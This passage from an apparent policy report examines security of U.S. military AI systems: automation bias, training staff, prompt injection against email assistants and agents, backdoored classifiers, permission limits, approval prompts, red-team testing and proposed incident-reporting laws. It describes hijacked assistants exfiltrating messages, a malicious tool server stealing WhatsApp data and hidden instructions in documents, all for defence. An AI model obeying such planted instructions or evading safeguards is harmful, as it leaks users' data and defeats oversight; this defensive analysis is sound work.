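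Both groups far more often made the opposite mistake of sticking to their own answer when the AI was right. This happened in about 45 per cent of the rounds, as often among cadets as among civilians. Some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. But a course that taught only distrust could make this mistake more common, and it can be as serious as trusting the AI when it is wrong. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian. As Kahn and colleagues recount, the crew rejected that identification and shot the aircraft down.

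#### Doctors and students

Studies show that automation bias can be strong even among doctors with years of training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the very experienced.

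A backdoor in a military image classifier would put analysts in a similar position. Experience protected the radiologists somewhat, but not nearly enough. The researchers planted many mistakes, which made the radiologists' error rate unusually high, so it does not predict how often a working radiologist or drone analyst would be misled. But rare errors may be even harder to catch. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

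*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that bias also increases when an answer is hard to check. The review adds that showing people the reasons for an AI system's decision does not reliably help, and sometimes makes them trust wrong advice more. A fluent justification from a hijacked assistant could easily have this effect. Staff should check an important answer against its sources rather than ask the assistant to explain itself, which only produces more text from the same model.

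Training people to use AI does not necessarily stop them from relying on it too much. A 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compared doctors who received some wrong chatbot advice with doctors who received only correct advice. DecenTrialz's registry entry for the trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists 44 participants, whose earlier AI training had to include practice in evaluating a model's output. A review, *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, reports that a randomised trial of this kind found significant automation bias among doctors. The Pakistani trial had no untrained group, so it could show whether trained doctors are still vulnerable but not how much their training had helped.

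Experiments with AI literacy lessons have had mixed results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a lesson improved how students managed their use of a chatbot in a science task. It also cites a 2025 study in which a short lesson did not reduce students' reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In a third experiment, *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026), participants learned about AI and writing prompts. The model then repeated their own wrong rankings back to them less often, but their errors still carried over into its advice. None of these experiments involved an attacker. They suggest that a lesson can change how people use a chatbot without necessarily helping them catch wrong answers.

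### From phishing to AI attacks

No published trial appears to have compared how staff trained to recognise prompt injection or poisoned output behave at work with how untrained staff do. The same is true of training drone operators to detect spoofing and military staff to resist automation bias. Any specific figure for how much a course will reduce successful attacks on AI systems is therefore a guess.

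The missing trial would not be hard to design. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), each participant completed eight tasks alone on manipulative websites and supervised an AI agent through eight more. DoD could add prompt injections to a similar set-up and give a random half of the participants a lesson a few months beforehand. Until someone does this, the phishing trials are the best available evidence, but they apply much better to some AI attacks than to others.

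The results of the phishing trials probably carry over best to an assistant that asks permission to send a message nobody requested. As with a phishing email, a user in a hurry can still notice something suspicious on the screen and stop the attack by not clicking. A lesson might work better here than in the phishing trials. The hospital's "untrained" staff had already taken a yearly course that covered phishing, so the trial measured the benefit of one more lesson. Many DoD staff have never heard of prompt injection, so a first lesson could teach them more than an extra lesson taught the hospital staff. But people who approve dozens of harmless requests a day may soon stop reading them.

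Training is even better suited to stopping people from pasting sensitive data into a public chatbot, because nothing is hidden from the user. But the phishing trials are less informative about this problem, because they measured whether people could recognise a trick, and a captain with a deadline may paste the data despite knowing the rule.

The comparison breaks down for attacks that show the user nothing. A careful reader can examine the sender's address and the link in a phishing email, but not an instruction in white type like those in *Too Easily Fooled?* (2025). Reports cannot make up for this either. If an attack has so faint a sign that only one person in 1,000 would report it, then the chance of at least one report from 100 people is

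1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 10 per cent

compared with near certainty for the phishing email.

### Why general suspicion fails

A course designer might respond by teaching staff to look for hidden instructions in every document they give to an assistant. Suppose that 1 document in 10,000 is malicious, and that trained readers catch 80 per cent of the malicious ones but also raise a false alarm about 2 per cent of the harmless ones. These readers would be remarkably good. If *b* is the share of documents that are malicious, *c* the share of those that readers catch, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

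share of alarms that are real = *b* · *c* / (*b* · *c* + (1 − *b*) · *f*)

In a million documents, 100 are malicious, and readers catch 80 of them. They also raise 19,998 false alarms, so only about 1 in 250 alarms is real.

For a major who reads 40 documents each working day, this means about four false alarms a week and one malicious document a year. After a few months of false alarms, most people would stop checking for malicious documents. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.008 per cent, or 1 in 12,500 harmless documents.

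Both the share of malicious documents and the readers' skill are assumptions. If an adversary targeted a unit and 1 in 100 of its documents was malicious, about 29 per cent of alarms would be real, and general suspicion would make more sense for a while. But a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent may be too low for this task. In October 2026, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested 16 AI models on web pages with and without injections. Among the models that were simply instructed to find injections, even the highest-scoring one wrongly flagged about 14 to 15 per cent of the harmless pages. At 14 per cent, with the other assumptions unchanged, only about 1 alarm in 1,750 would be real.

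The employees in Lain and colleagues' trial raised far fewer false alarms because nobody asked them to judge every email. They reported what seemed odd to them, and over 15 months they reported about one harmless message for every six people. Training for ordinary users should aim for the same behaviour. Staff don't need to inspect every document for an attack to notice that an assistant has asked to email a stranger or has ranked the most expensive bid first without a reason, and either is unusual enough to report.

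## Safeguards that work when staff notice nothing

The major whose assistant forwarded a month of fuel messages had nothing odd to report, and neither did the analyst who never saw the mislabelled truck. Engineers have to build the system so that attacks like these fail, or do little harm, even when nobody notices them.

### Poisoned data and altered models

A provenance record shows where data came from and who has changed it since. For the Army unit's drone pictures, it would list each picture's flight, supplier and labeller, and every version of the classifier trained on it. Software can capture most of this as the pictures arrive. Typing it in by hand, at 30 seconds a picture, would take about 83 hours for 10,000 pictures. Training data is one of six components covered by the supply-chain guidance that the NSA and its allies issued in March 2026, according to TechInformed. The others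 are models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services.

Even a perfect record of where the pictures came from would not have exposed the contractor's dishonest employee, because they did come from the contractor. Such a record is mainly useful afterwards, when the unit needs to know which 3,000 pictures to remove. Ordinary work, such as resizing the pictures or merging two folders, can easily destroy the link to the source.

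A digital signature lets a buyer detect changes made to a model after the developer finished it. The developer's software computes a fingerprint of the file, *h* = *H*(file), which in practice changes if even one bit of the file does. It then signs *h* with a private key that only the developer holds. The buyer recomputes the fingerprint and uses the developer's public key to check that it matches the signed one. This check is easy, but guarding the private key takes more work, because anyone who steals it can sign any file.

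A model that someone poisoned before the developer signed it will still pass a signature check. The signature should cover the settings and the chat template as well as the weights, because anything it leaves out can be changed without invalidating it. The weak point is often the software that loads the model. If a missing signature triggers only a warning, an engineer with a deadline will probably click past it, so the software should refuse to load unsigned files.

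Safe file formats guard against model serialization attacks. Engineers may have to convert older models, and should do so on an isolated machine because conversion requires opening the unsafe file. Some models need custom code and will not work after conversion. Conversion does not remove a backdoor in the weights. This safeguard usually fails when someone makes an exception for one urgently needed model and nobody later withdraws the exception.

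None of these three measures can find a backdoor that was in the model from the start. To estimate how often its defences would catch one, the unit can test them on triggers that the people who built the defences have never seen. One team plants backdoors in 20 copies of the classifier and keeps the triggers secret. A second team examines these copies, mixed with clean ones, using its normal methods. If the second team finds 12 of the 20, its true detection rate for backdoors of this kind is probably between 39 and 78 per cent.

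Training 20 copies of a small image classifier is affordable, but only the vendor could train 20 copies of a commercial language model, and the cost would be enormous. The result also provides no evidence about triggers unlike the ones the first team thought of, and the team's triggers are no longer useful once the second team knows them.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An AI agent that follows a hidden instruction can still use only the permissions it has. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the NSA and four other American and allied agencies, describes how those permissions grow.

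In the agencies' example, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every recorded action.

The remedy is to give each agent its own account with only the permissions its task needs, and to check those permissions at every action instead of once at start-up. This takes engineering time, and users have to wait when they want the agent to do something new. Over time, people also add permissions for one-off jobs and forget to remove them. These controls do not protect against false answers, such as a wrong ranking of bids.

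The agencies go further and recommend agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that would rule out using an agent on a mailbox full of fuel delivery dates, and it is hard to reconcile with DoD's plans for its classified networks. The agencies also suggest considering whether a low-value task needs doing at all, and dropping such a task takes less work than securing an agent to do it.

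### Keeping strangers' text away from commands

Developers can also split the assistant into two models. Suppose the major asks it to send the colonel the date of the next convoy meeting. The first model sees only this request and writes a plan: find the message about the meeting, extract the date, and send it to the colonel's address in the directory. The second model reads the message but has no tools, and the software accepts only a date from it. A hidden instruction in the message can still produce a wrong date, but it cannot change the recipient.

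This is a much stronger protection than asking one model to ignore suspicious text, but it makes the assistant less flexible. The assistant can no longer carry out a request such as "do whatever the depot asks in its email", because the plan would depend on a stranger's words. An attacker can also still influence summaries, because they are free text. The separation fails if a developer feeds the second model's text back to the first for convenience. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), which covers a widely used standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data, describes this kind of failure in chains of agents, where one agent's output becomes an instruction to the next.

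Filters are easier to add. The law firm Reed Smith, summarising the agencies' advice on agents, describes filters placed between the user and the AI, but a filter only there would miss the fake newsletter, which arrives through the mailbox. Filters also have to screen documents, web pages and the tools' own descriptions. In one demonstration that the NSA recounts, a malicious tool server used its description to make an assistant hand over WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server.

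Reed Smith also lists "consensus controls", which require several agents to agree before an action goes ahead. Each extra agent uses more computing power, and the controls help less if the agents run on the same model.

### Asking a person first

The software can wait for the user's approval before taking a consequential action, such as sending a message outside DoD, but this works only if the user reads the request.

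If an assistant requests approval 40 times a working day, its user will see about 9,200 requests a year, of which perhaps one is hostile. After approving thousands of harmless requests, the user reasonably expects the next one to be harmless too and learns to click without reading. If the assistant requests approval only before writing to an outside address, and that happens once a day, the number falls to 230 a year. The hostile request is still rare, but a person can plausibly read one request a day. Since frequent requests make users less likely to read each one, DoD should remove those that protect little.

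If the hijacked model writes the approval request, the major may see only "Send weekly update?" The mail system should write the request instead and show the actual recipient, text and attachments.

Approvals can also go out of date. The NSA points out that after a user approves a tool server, it can often gain new abilities or access to more data without a new approval. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration had a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use, so even a user who had read the original request carefully would have lost the messages. Software can prevent this by cancelling the approval whenever the tool changes, although users then have more requests to click through.

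### Stopping leaks

Approved AI tools keep sensitive text on systems that DoD controls. DoD has to pay for licences and hosting, and the tools don't stop a captain from entering the same text into a public chatbot on a personal phone.

Access rules limit what an assistant can reveal. The usual rule is that it may open only what its user may open. The agencies' guidance on agents gives an example of a violation, a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings. But the rule doesn't protect files in old shared folders that many users have forgotten they can open. Nobody would find a personnel file there by browsing, but an assistant can find it in seconds. Someone has to clean up those permissions before the assistant is deployed, which is slow, tedious work.

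Filters search prompts and answers for patterns such as identity numbers or classification markings. They miss sensitive text that carries no marking, such as a list of names and arrival dates. If half a million people send ten prompts a day and a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent, it will produce 50,000 false alarms daily, far too many for security staff to read. Warning users before they send the text would be more practical. For answers, restricting where data can be sent is more dependable than trying to detect sensitive text, but the EchoLeak attack got past such a restriction through an approved Microsoft service. Engineers therefore have to check whether each approved address can pass data on to somewhere else.

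Congress may soon have DoD test automated tools for this. Section 234 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in the text of 8 December, provides for a pilot programme on "automated data security posture management technologies" for AI systems. These products generally scan an organisation's storage, find sensitive files, identify who and what can open them, and flag access that looks too broad. They could find the forgotten personnel file before an assistant does, but they cannot show whether an assistant will follow instructions in a hostile email. Somebody also still has to decide whether each flagged permission is a mistake.

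### How DoD tests its systems

The central AI office has asked outsiders to look for weaknesses in AI systems. It ran a red-teaming exercise with a cash bounty in spring 2024, and in January 2025 DoD announced the results of another, on military medicine, run by the non-profit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts tested three language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as a chatbot. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reports over 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases".

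That is about four findings per participant, but it is not a failure rate. Without the number of attempts, nobody can tell whether the models failed often or the participants simply tried many times. A potential vulnerability may also turn out to be harmless or a duplicate. Clinicians are good judges of dangerous medical advice, which is a reason to involve them, but they may not be good at writing hidden instructions. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reported that DoD planned to build test datasets from the exercise. These may be the most useful result, because testers can run them again on each new model.

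A spokesperson for the AI office told DefenseScoop that the exercise was "complementary" to its efforts to speed up adoption of generative AI, so the same office was both promoting the technology and looking for its faults. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls for DoD to move past pilots and "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations", and to allow for red teaming before deployment.

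The main effort for weapons and vehicles is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme of DARPA, the department's agency for advanced research. Researchers have mostly tried their attacks in laboratories, so the operational risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. The programme is meant to build a model red team that attacks autonomous ground and air systems in realistic exercises, and to learn how an adversary might combine several weaknesses.

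SABER is to last 24 months and has four stages, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Proposals were due in May 2025, so the work probably runs into 2027. No exercise results appear to be public yet. DARPA (2025) told prospective bidders that language models were outside the programme's scope, so even good results would not show whether GenAI.mil is secure, and the email assistant needs a separate test.

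The NSA mostly contributes advice. Its newest guidance, on the protocol for connecting tools, dates from 20 May 2026. The guidance on agents came out about three weeks earlier. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) says it was the first from the five English-speaking intelligence allies to deal specifically with agents. The supply-chain guidance followed guidance on deploying AI systems in April 2024 and on data security, with ten recommendations, in May 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) describes both earlier documents.

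The two newest documents differ slightly. In the one on agents, the agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, while in the one on the protocol, the NSA argues that agents bring risks that established defence strategies "do not adequately address". Both can be right if DoD keeps its existing process for approving systems and adds new controls to it. The NSA's practical advice supports that reading. It recommends running tool servers locally where possible, auditing their code, and avoiding the many popular ones that nobody maintains any more.

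### Engineering or training

In September 2026 Kirsten Davies, the CIO, argued that "we have to throw technology at the cyber problem" and that DoD should use its existing skilled people "in a much more effective way" (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). The 24,000 empty cyber posts are an obvious reason to do this. Davies's views have carried more weight since November, when she also temporarily took over as White House national cyber director (Rozen, 2026, *Pentagon CIO replaces White House national cyber director after tech outages*).

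A change to GenAI.mil protects every user on the day engineers make it, including a sailor who is not due for a course until 2029. An awareness course reaches people one at a time, and the phishing trials suggest that many will learn little from it.

But cancelling a course would free much less than its full cost for engineering. Most of that cost is staff time, and DoD cannot use a clerk's freed hours for engineering. It could move only the money that pays for writing and running the course. Engineering should still have priority for that money.

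Engineering controls also depend on people. Someone gave the procurement agent access to everything, and someone has to notice that the logs look too normal. The technology that Davies wants may also need protection. The Army's Project Griffin aims to build agents that read network sensor data and automatically act against intruders. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (Harper, 2026) quotes an Army official as saying that if the agents are vulnerable, "that just made it worse". An intruder can get text into a sensor's records, for instance through a web request, and an agent that reads those records also reads the intruder's text.

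Davies does not seem to think technology can replace people. The CIO told contractors in June that "compliance does not equal security", Breaking Defense reported. According to AFCEA's *Developing the Next Generation of Cyber Talent Is a Priority* (2026), the message of the same conference speech and an interview was that digital advances alone cannot replace critical thinkers. Training money is probably best spent on the relatively small group who set permissions, approve connections and read logs, since one careless administrator can expose thousands of users.

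### The choice for the email assistant

Suppose a headquarters gives 500 officers an email assistant like the major's. Over a year the assistants process *n* = 1,000 hostile emails, and the model obeys a share *q* = 2 per cent of them. If people stop a share *s* of the resulting attempts, the expected number of thefts is

*n* · *q* · (1 − *s*)

which is 20 if nobody stops any. Each officer has the assistant write ten messages a day, one of them to an outside address, and works 230 days a year. Approving a message, or opening a draft and sending it, takes five seconds. Training takes ten minutes a year. Half of untrained officers refuse a hostile request, and training raises that to 60 per cent, which is generous given the phishing trials.

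| Design | Share stopped | Thefts a year | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends by itself, officers untrained | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Sends by itself, officers trained | 0 | 20 | 83 |
| Asks before sending outside, officers untrained | 50 per cent | 10 | 160 |
| Asks before sending outside, officers trained | 60 per cent | 8 | 243 |
| Can only write drafts | All automatic sending | 0 by this route | 1,600 |

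All of these inputs are assumptions, and since the same email tends to work on all identical assistants or none, there could be no thefts in a real year or far more than 20. The order of the options is more reliable than the numbers. Training alone prevents no thefts here, because the officers have nothing to spot. Once the assistant has to ask, training prevents two more thefts and takes 83 hours, or about 42 hours per theft prevented.

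Removing the power to send takes the most time of any option, a little over three hours per officer per year. Compared with approval and training together, it takes about 170 more hours for each additional theft it prevents. That may be too much for an office that handles newsletters and room bookings, but it is little for a staff that handles fuel deliveries in wartime. The officers also get to read each message before it goes out under their name.

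The administrator has to remove the assistant's permission to send mail in the mail system, because an instruction not to send mail would not reliably stop the model. They must also block the other ways the assistant could send information out, such as calendar invitations, forwarding rules, shared documents and images that load from the internet. A hijacked assistant can still write a message to a stranger and leave it among genuine drafts, where a busy officer might send it. Officers therefore need about a minute of training to check the address line of every draft and to report any draft they did not ask for.

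## Measuring whether the mandate has improved security

A congressional aide who wants to know whether the training and safeguards work can ask DoD for documents and figures but cannot test anything. An inspector from the Government Accountability Office or the department's inspector general's office can also sample a unit's records and question its staff. A commander can stage a mock attack at short notice, but only on one unit. All of them will probably see training completion rates first, because those are the easiest figures to produce.

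### Six measures, from weak to strong

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Courses completed | Who reached the last page | People can finish without learning anything, and the list of who needs the course may be wrong |
| Quiz scores | What people know that day | Knowledge fades, and people do not always act on it |
| Behaviour in unannounced drills | What people do during ordinary work | An easy drill makes any unit look good, and colleagues warn one another |
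| Share and speed of reports | Whether a warning reaches someone who can act | Staff may report everything, or nobody may act on the reports |
| Red team success, before and after | Whether the system withstands attack | The system may resist only the attacks it has met before |
| Incidents in use | Harm that has actually happened | Unnoticed attacks are missing, and better reporting raises the count |

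The ranking reflects how close each measure comes to real harm. The strongest measures are also the hardest to interpret.

#### Courses and quizzes

Suppose a headquarters lists 150 people who need a lesson on agent permissions, and 147 of them complete it, a rate of 98 per cent. If another 30 clerks have built agents on GenAI.mil but are not on the list and have not taken the lesson, the true rate is 147 out of 180, or 82 per cent. This is a realistic risk because DoD has had trouble identifying its AI workforce before. An inspector should therefore check the portal's record of who has built agents before looking at certificates.

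Inspectors also need a standard, because an audit normally compares what an organisation did with what a law or policy required. Congress set no pass mark in section 1512, so what auditors can record as a failure depends partly on DoD's policy. Without a pass mark, an auditor who found that half of a unit approved hostile requests could report it but would struggle to call it a violation. If the policy required 90 per cent of agent builders to pass a permissions exercise, the auditor could record a lower pass rate as a failure that the department had to answer.

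A quiz is more informative if people take it before the lesson, straight afterwards and again four months later, with different questions each time. If the average score rises from 50 per cent to 85 and then falls to 55, the lasting gain is five points, whereas testing only on the day of the lesson would have shown a gain of 35.

#### Drills and reports

In a drill, testers might make an AI assistant ask its user to approve a message to an unfamiliar address, which the testers control. Staff are doing their normal work, so the result is much better evidence than a quiz score. But the first person who recognises the drill may warn the whole office, and later results would then mostly reflect the warning. Requests also vary in difficulty, so a unit that did better in June than in January may simply have had an easier drill.

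Someone who refuses a hostile request protects only their own mailbox, so testers should record how many people report the request and how long the first report takes to reach someone who can block the sender.

They should also plant a few requests that are unusual but harmless. If a lesson raises the share of hostile requests that people report from 20 to 30 per cent, and the share of harmless ones from 2 to 12 per cent, it has probably taught them to report more of both kinds.

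#### Red team results

Suppose a red team succeeded in 20 per cent of its attempts last year, and the same attacks now succeed 2 per cent of the time. That looks like a tenfold improvement, but the developer may have trained the new model on those very attacks. The testers therefore write fresh ones and try them on both versions:

| | Last year's attacks | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 20 per cent | 30 per cent |
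| New version | 2 per cent | 15 per cent |

The new version is about twice as good as the old one, not ten times, against an adversary who also writes fresh attacks. The testers can measure this only if someone has kept the old version running.

Red teams can also help separate the effects of training and engineering if they record where each attack stopped. Of 200 planted emails, the model might ignore 190, the mail system might block six of the resulting messages, users might refuse two, and two might get through. Training could then account for at most two of the 198 failed attacks. If DoD had trained its staff and cut the assistant's permissions in the same month, nobody could have worked this out from the overall success rate of 1 per cent.

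#### Incidents in use

Suppose 100 attacks succeed in one year and staff notice and report 10 per cent of them, so the official count is ten. The next year, after training and repairs, only 60 succeed, but staff report 30 per cent, so the count is 18. Successful attacks have fallen by 40 per cent while the official count has risen by 80 per cent. An aide who saw only the count would conclude that security had worsened, and a service that wanted to look good could lower its count by discouraging reports.

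Drills can partly correct for unreported attacks. If staff report 30 per cent of planted attacks, dividing the 18 real reports by 0.3 gives an estimate of 60 successful attacks. This works only for attacks that resemble the planted ones. The theft of the major's fuel messages left nothing for staff to notice, so the estimate would miss it however many drills about approval requests were run.

Small counts are also unreliable. A fall from 12 incidents one year to six the next could be due to chance. If 18 incidents were spread at random over two equally dangerous years, the second year would have six or fewer about 12 per cent of the time.

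### A drill large enough to trust

Suppose that 20 per cent of staff currently report a hostile approval request, which is within the range Lain and colleagues estimated for phishing. DoD wants to know whether a ten-minute lesson raises the rate to 30 per cent. It gives the lesson to a randomly chosen half of the participants and runs the same drill for everyone four months later.

With few participants, luck can hide a real improvement or imitate one. Researchers commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a difference when the lesson does nothing. They also want an 80 per cent chance, called the power, of detecting the improvement if it is real. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two reporting rates and *p̄* is their average, each group needs

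*n* = [1.96 · √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and stand for the 5 per cent risk and the 80 per cent power. With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, *n* is about 293. On average, 88 of the 293 people with the lesson would then report the request, compared with 59 of the 293 without it, and luck alone seldom produces a gap that wide. Even so, one such drill in five would miss a real improvement of this size.

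#### When whole units take part

The calculation assumes that DoD assigns people one by one and that each decides independently. In practice, DoD would have to assign whole units, because people who took the lesson would tell their colleagues about it. Members of a unit also share a commander, a workload and a habit of reporting things or letting them pass, so their decisions are not independent.

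Statisticians express this resemblance as an intraclass correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if members of a unit are no more alike than strangers and 1 if everyone in a unit always does the same thing. With an average reporting rate of 20 per cent, even a *ρ* of 0.05 means that units' own rates typically differ from the average by about nine points, so one unit may be at 11 per cent and another at 29 before either gets the lesson. If the more diligent units happen to get it, the lesson will seem more effective than it is.

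For units of *m* people, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) · *ρ* = 1 + 49 · 0.05 = 3.45

which raises 293 to about 1,010 people per group, or 21 units of 50. Fifty people from one unit provide only about as much information as 14 picked from all over the department. Making the units bigger hardly helps. At the same correlation, a single base with 5,000 people would count for about 20, so a drill at one large base is a poor way to judge a lesson meant for everyone.

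The 0.05 is an assumption, and DoD would have to estimate the real value from its first drills. If it were 0.10, each group would need about 1,730 people.

If DoD overlooked this and ran the drill with six units of 50 people in each group, because 300 is more than 293, it would have only about a one in three chance of detecting the improvement. If the lesson had no effect and analysts treated the 300 people in each group as independent, they would still report an effect about 29 per cent of the time, instead of the intended 5 per cent.

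#### The Army's missing figures

The Army published none of these details to support its claim that the yearly course made no difference compared with lighter training. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether its comparison was large enough to rule out any useful benefit or too small to detect one.

If the Army had compared two groups of 300 soldiers and 20 per cent of each had reported an attack, the observed difference would be zero. The 95 per cent margin of error would be about six percentage points either way if soldiers had been assigned individually, and about 12 if they had been assigned in units of 50. With assignment by unit, the result would therefore be compatible with a yearly course that raised reporting by half.

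Detecting a smaller benefit requires a much larger comparison. A drop from 14 to 12 per cent, like the one in the hospital phishing trial, would take about 4,400 people per group to detect, or about 15,300 per group if people are assigned in units of 50. The Army has enough soldiers for a comparison of either size, so its finding could be sound.

To let others judge, it would have to publish the outcome it counted, the numbers of soldiers and units, the margin of error, and how it decided which units got which training. Publishing this information would not help an attacker. How units were assigned matters because commanders may have chosen the lighter training for units that were already careful, which could hide a real benefit of the course. The outcome matters because confirmed intrusions may have been too rare for any comparison.

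### From a report to a repair

The major who refuses a strange request cannot change what the mail assistant is allowed to do, and relies on an incident report to alert the engineer who can. A report does little for security if nobody acts on it promptly, so DoD should also measure how long it takes to contain an attack after the first report, and whether the same attack works again a month later. If containment takes three weeks, another hour of awareness training is a poor use of staff time.

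DoD may soon have to build such a system for AI. In the May 2026 draft of its part of the fiscal 2027 defence act, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a central programme for reporting, tracking, analysing and fixing AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The law firm Wiley notes in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) that no federal programme yet monitors AI incidents comprehensively.

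#### What would count

The draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission or behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The last category covers near misses, such as when the mail assistant tries to forward the fuel messages and the major refuses. Near misses are usually more common than losses, so patterns show up in them sooner.

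The definition does not clearly cover a leak in which a captain pastes a list of names into a public chatbot, because the AI system does not cause the leak. DoD would have to keep counting such leaks through its usual security channels, or staff might not know which of two offices to tell.

#### What would happen to a report

The Secretary would name an official to receive the reports and decide whether each one needs a response across the department, within one programme or locally. For a department-wide problem, DoD would need a written plan of correction, and the system could stay in use only after someone confirmed that the fixes were in place. This is the strongest provision in the draft because a clerk's report could affect whether a system stays in use.

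It also gives the official a reason to choose a milder category, because the strictest one could interrupt a portal with 1.7 million users. The draft requires confirmation only of the plan's fixes, "if any", so a plan without fixes might meet the requirement. An inspector should therefore reread a sample of the reports that the official classed as local.

Service members, civilians, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make good-faith reports through a protected channel. Each year from 2027 to 2031, DoD would give Congress the number and categories of these reports, the main trends and any recommended changes. The draft does not require DoD to state how many people use each system or how quickly it fixed each problem. An aide would need both to interpret the count. For example, if reports double while the number of users triples, reports per user fall by a third.

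Another section of the draft would require reports, at least twice a year until the end of 2032, on software that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. The reports would list the systems the department had approved, restricted or suspended under its updated policy. If they never listed a restriction, Congress could reasonably ask whether the reviews were serious.

#### Burden and secrecy

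Wiley, a firm that advises government contractors, calls the definitions "incredibly broad" because they go beyond cyber incidents to harms the draft doesn't define. It expects extra compliance work that could affect the pace of AI adoption. It also suggests that companies may hesitate to show DoD unfinished models if they have to report every weakness.

The burden could be considerable for DoD as well. If half a million people use generative AI daily and one in 1,000 reports an odd answer each day, the official will receive 500 reports a day. But a narrower definition would require clerks to decide whether an odd answer was an attack, which they are badly placed to do. It would be better to keep the definition broad and make reports easier to file and review, with a button in the portal that attaches the log automatically and software that groups similar reports.

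The worry about unfinished models is harder to answer, because DoD benefits from seeing a model early, when the developer can still fix it easily. DoD could ask for full reports only on models that its staff already use and let developers share test results on earlier versions informally. It would then learn less about how often a developer's models fail during development, but more than it would if the developer shared nothing.

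The protection for people who report may be too weak. The draft forbids retaliation "on the basis of that report alone", and Wiley points out that this protects contractors less than they may hope. The same gap affects staff. An officer who carelessly approves a hostile message is often the only witness, but could still be punished for the approval after reporting it. DoD could close much of the gap by promising not to punish honest mistakes that people report quickly, while keeping the power to punish deliberate misuse.

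A public description of an unrepaired flaw helps attackers, and companies want to protect their trade secrets. The draft requires the yearly report to be unclassified but allows a classified annex, which is sensible if DoD uses the annex honestly. Counts, categories and repair times can be public without showing anyone how to attack a system. If DoD put them all in the annex, only people with clearances could judge whether the mandate was working.

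### What contractors would have to report

Staff cannot report problems that only the vendor can see, such as stolen weights or tampering with training data. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act to address this. It would cover companies that have AI deals with DoD worth $100 million or more, according to Vincent's *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (2026).

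These companies would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them. They would also have to disclose who has access to the model's weights and training, any past evasion of safeguards, and any actions the model took unprompted. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete. DoD would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

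Vulnerabilities would have a looser deadline. A company would have seven days to report one from when it discovers that the vulnerability is material, meaning serious enough to matter, so it could delay the deadline by investigating slowly. An inspector could check for this by comparing the date of the first internal warning with the date the company declared the vulnerability material.

The $100 million threshold spares small firms the paperwork. The largest model developers would meet it, since DoD's 2025 contracts with four of them were worth up to $200 million each. But the contractor that labelled the Army unit's drone pictures would almost certainly fall below it, even though one dishonest employee there could plant a backdoor. The unit would have to write a reporting duty into its contract with that firm.

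Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), introduced in June, defines incidents in more technical detail, including poisoned training data, backdoors, and unauthorized changes to a model's standing instructions or safety filters. A company reporting under this definition could not easily argue that a poisoned dataset was merely a quality problem.

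The June bill would also help inspectors investigate incidents. Before DoD used AI for a high-consequence purpose, such as support for lethal targeting, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that the system kept adequate logs, that the department would monitor it after deployment, and that suitable training and a fallback were in place. An assistant that handles wartime fuel deliveries might also count as high-consequence, because the bill's definition mentions mission-critical logistics. Without adequate logs, an inspector who learned of the major's missing messages months later might find no trace of the email that caused the theft.

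### The texts of December 2026

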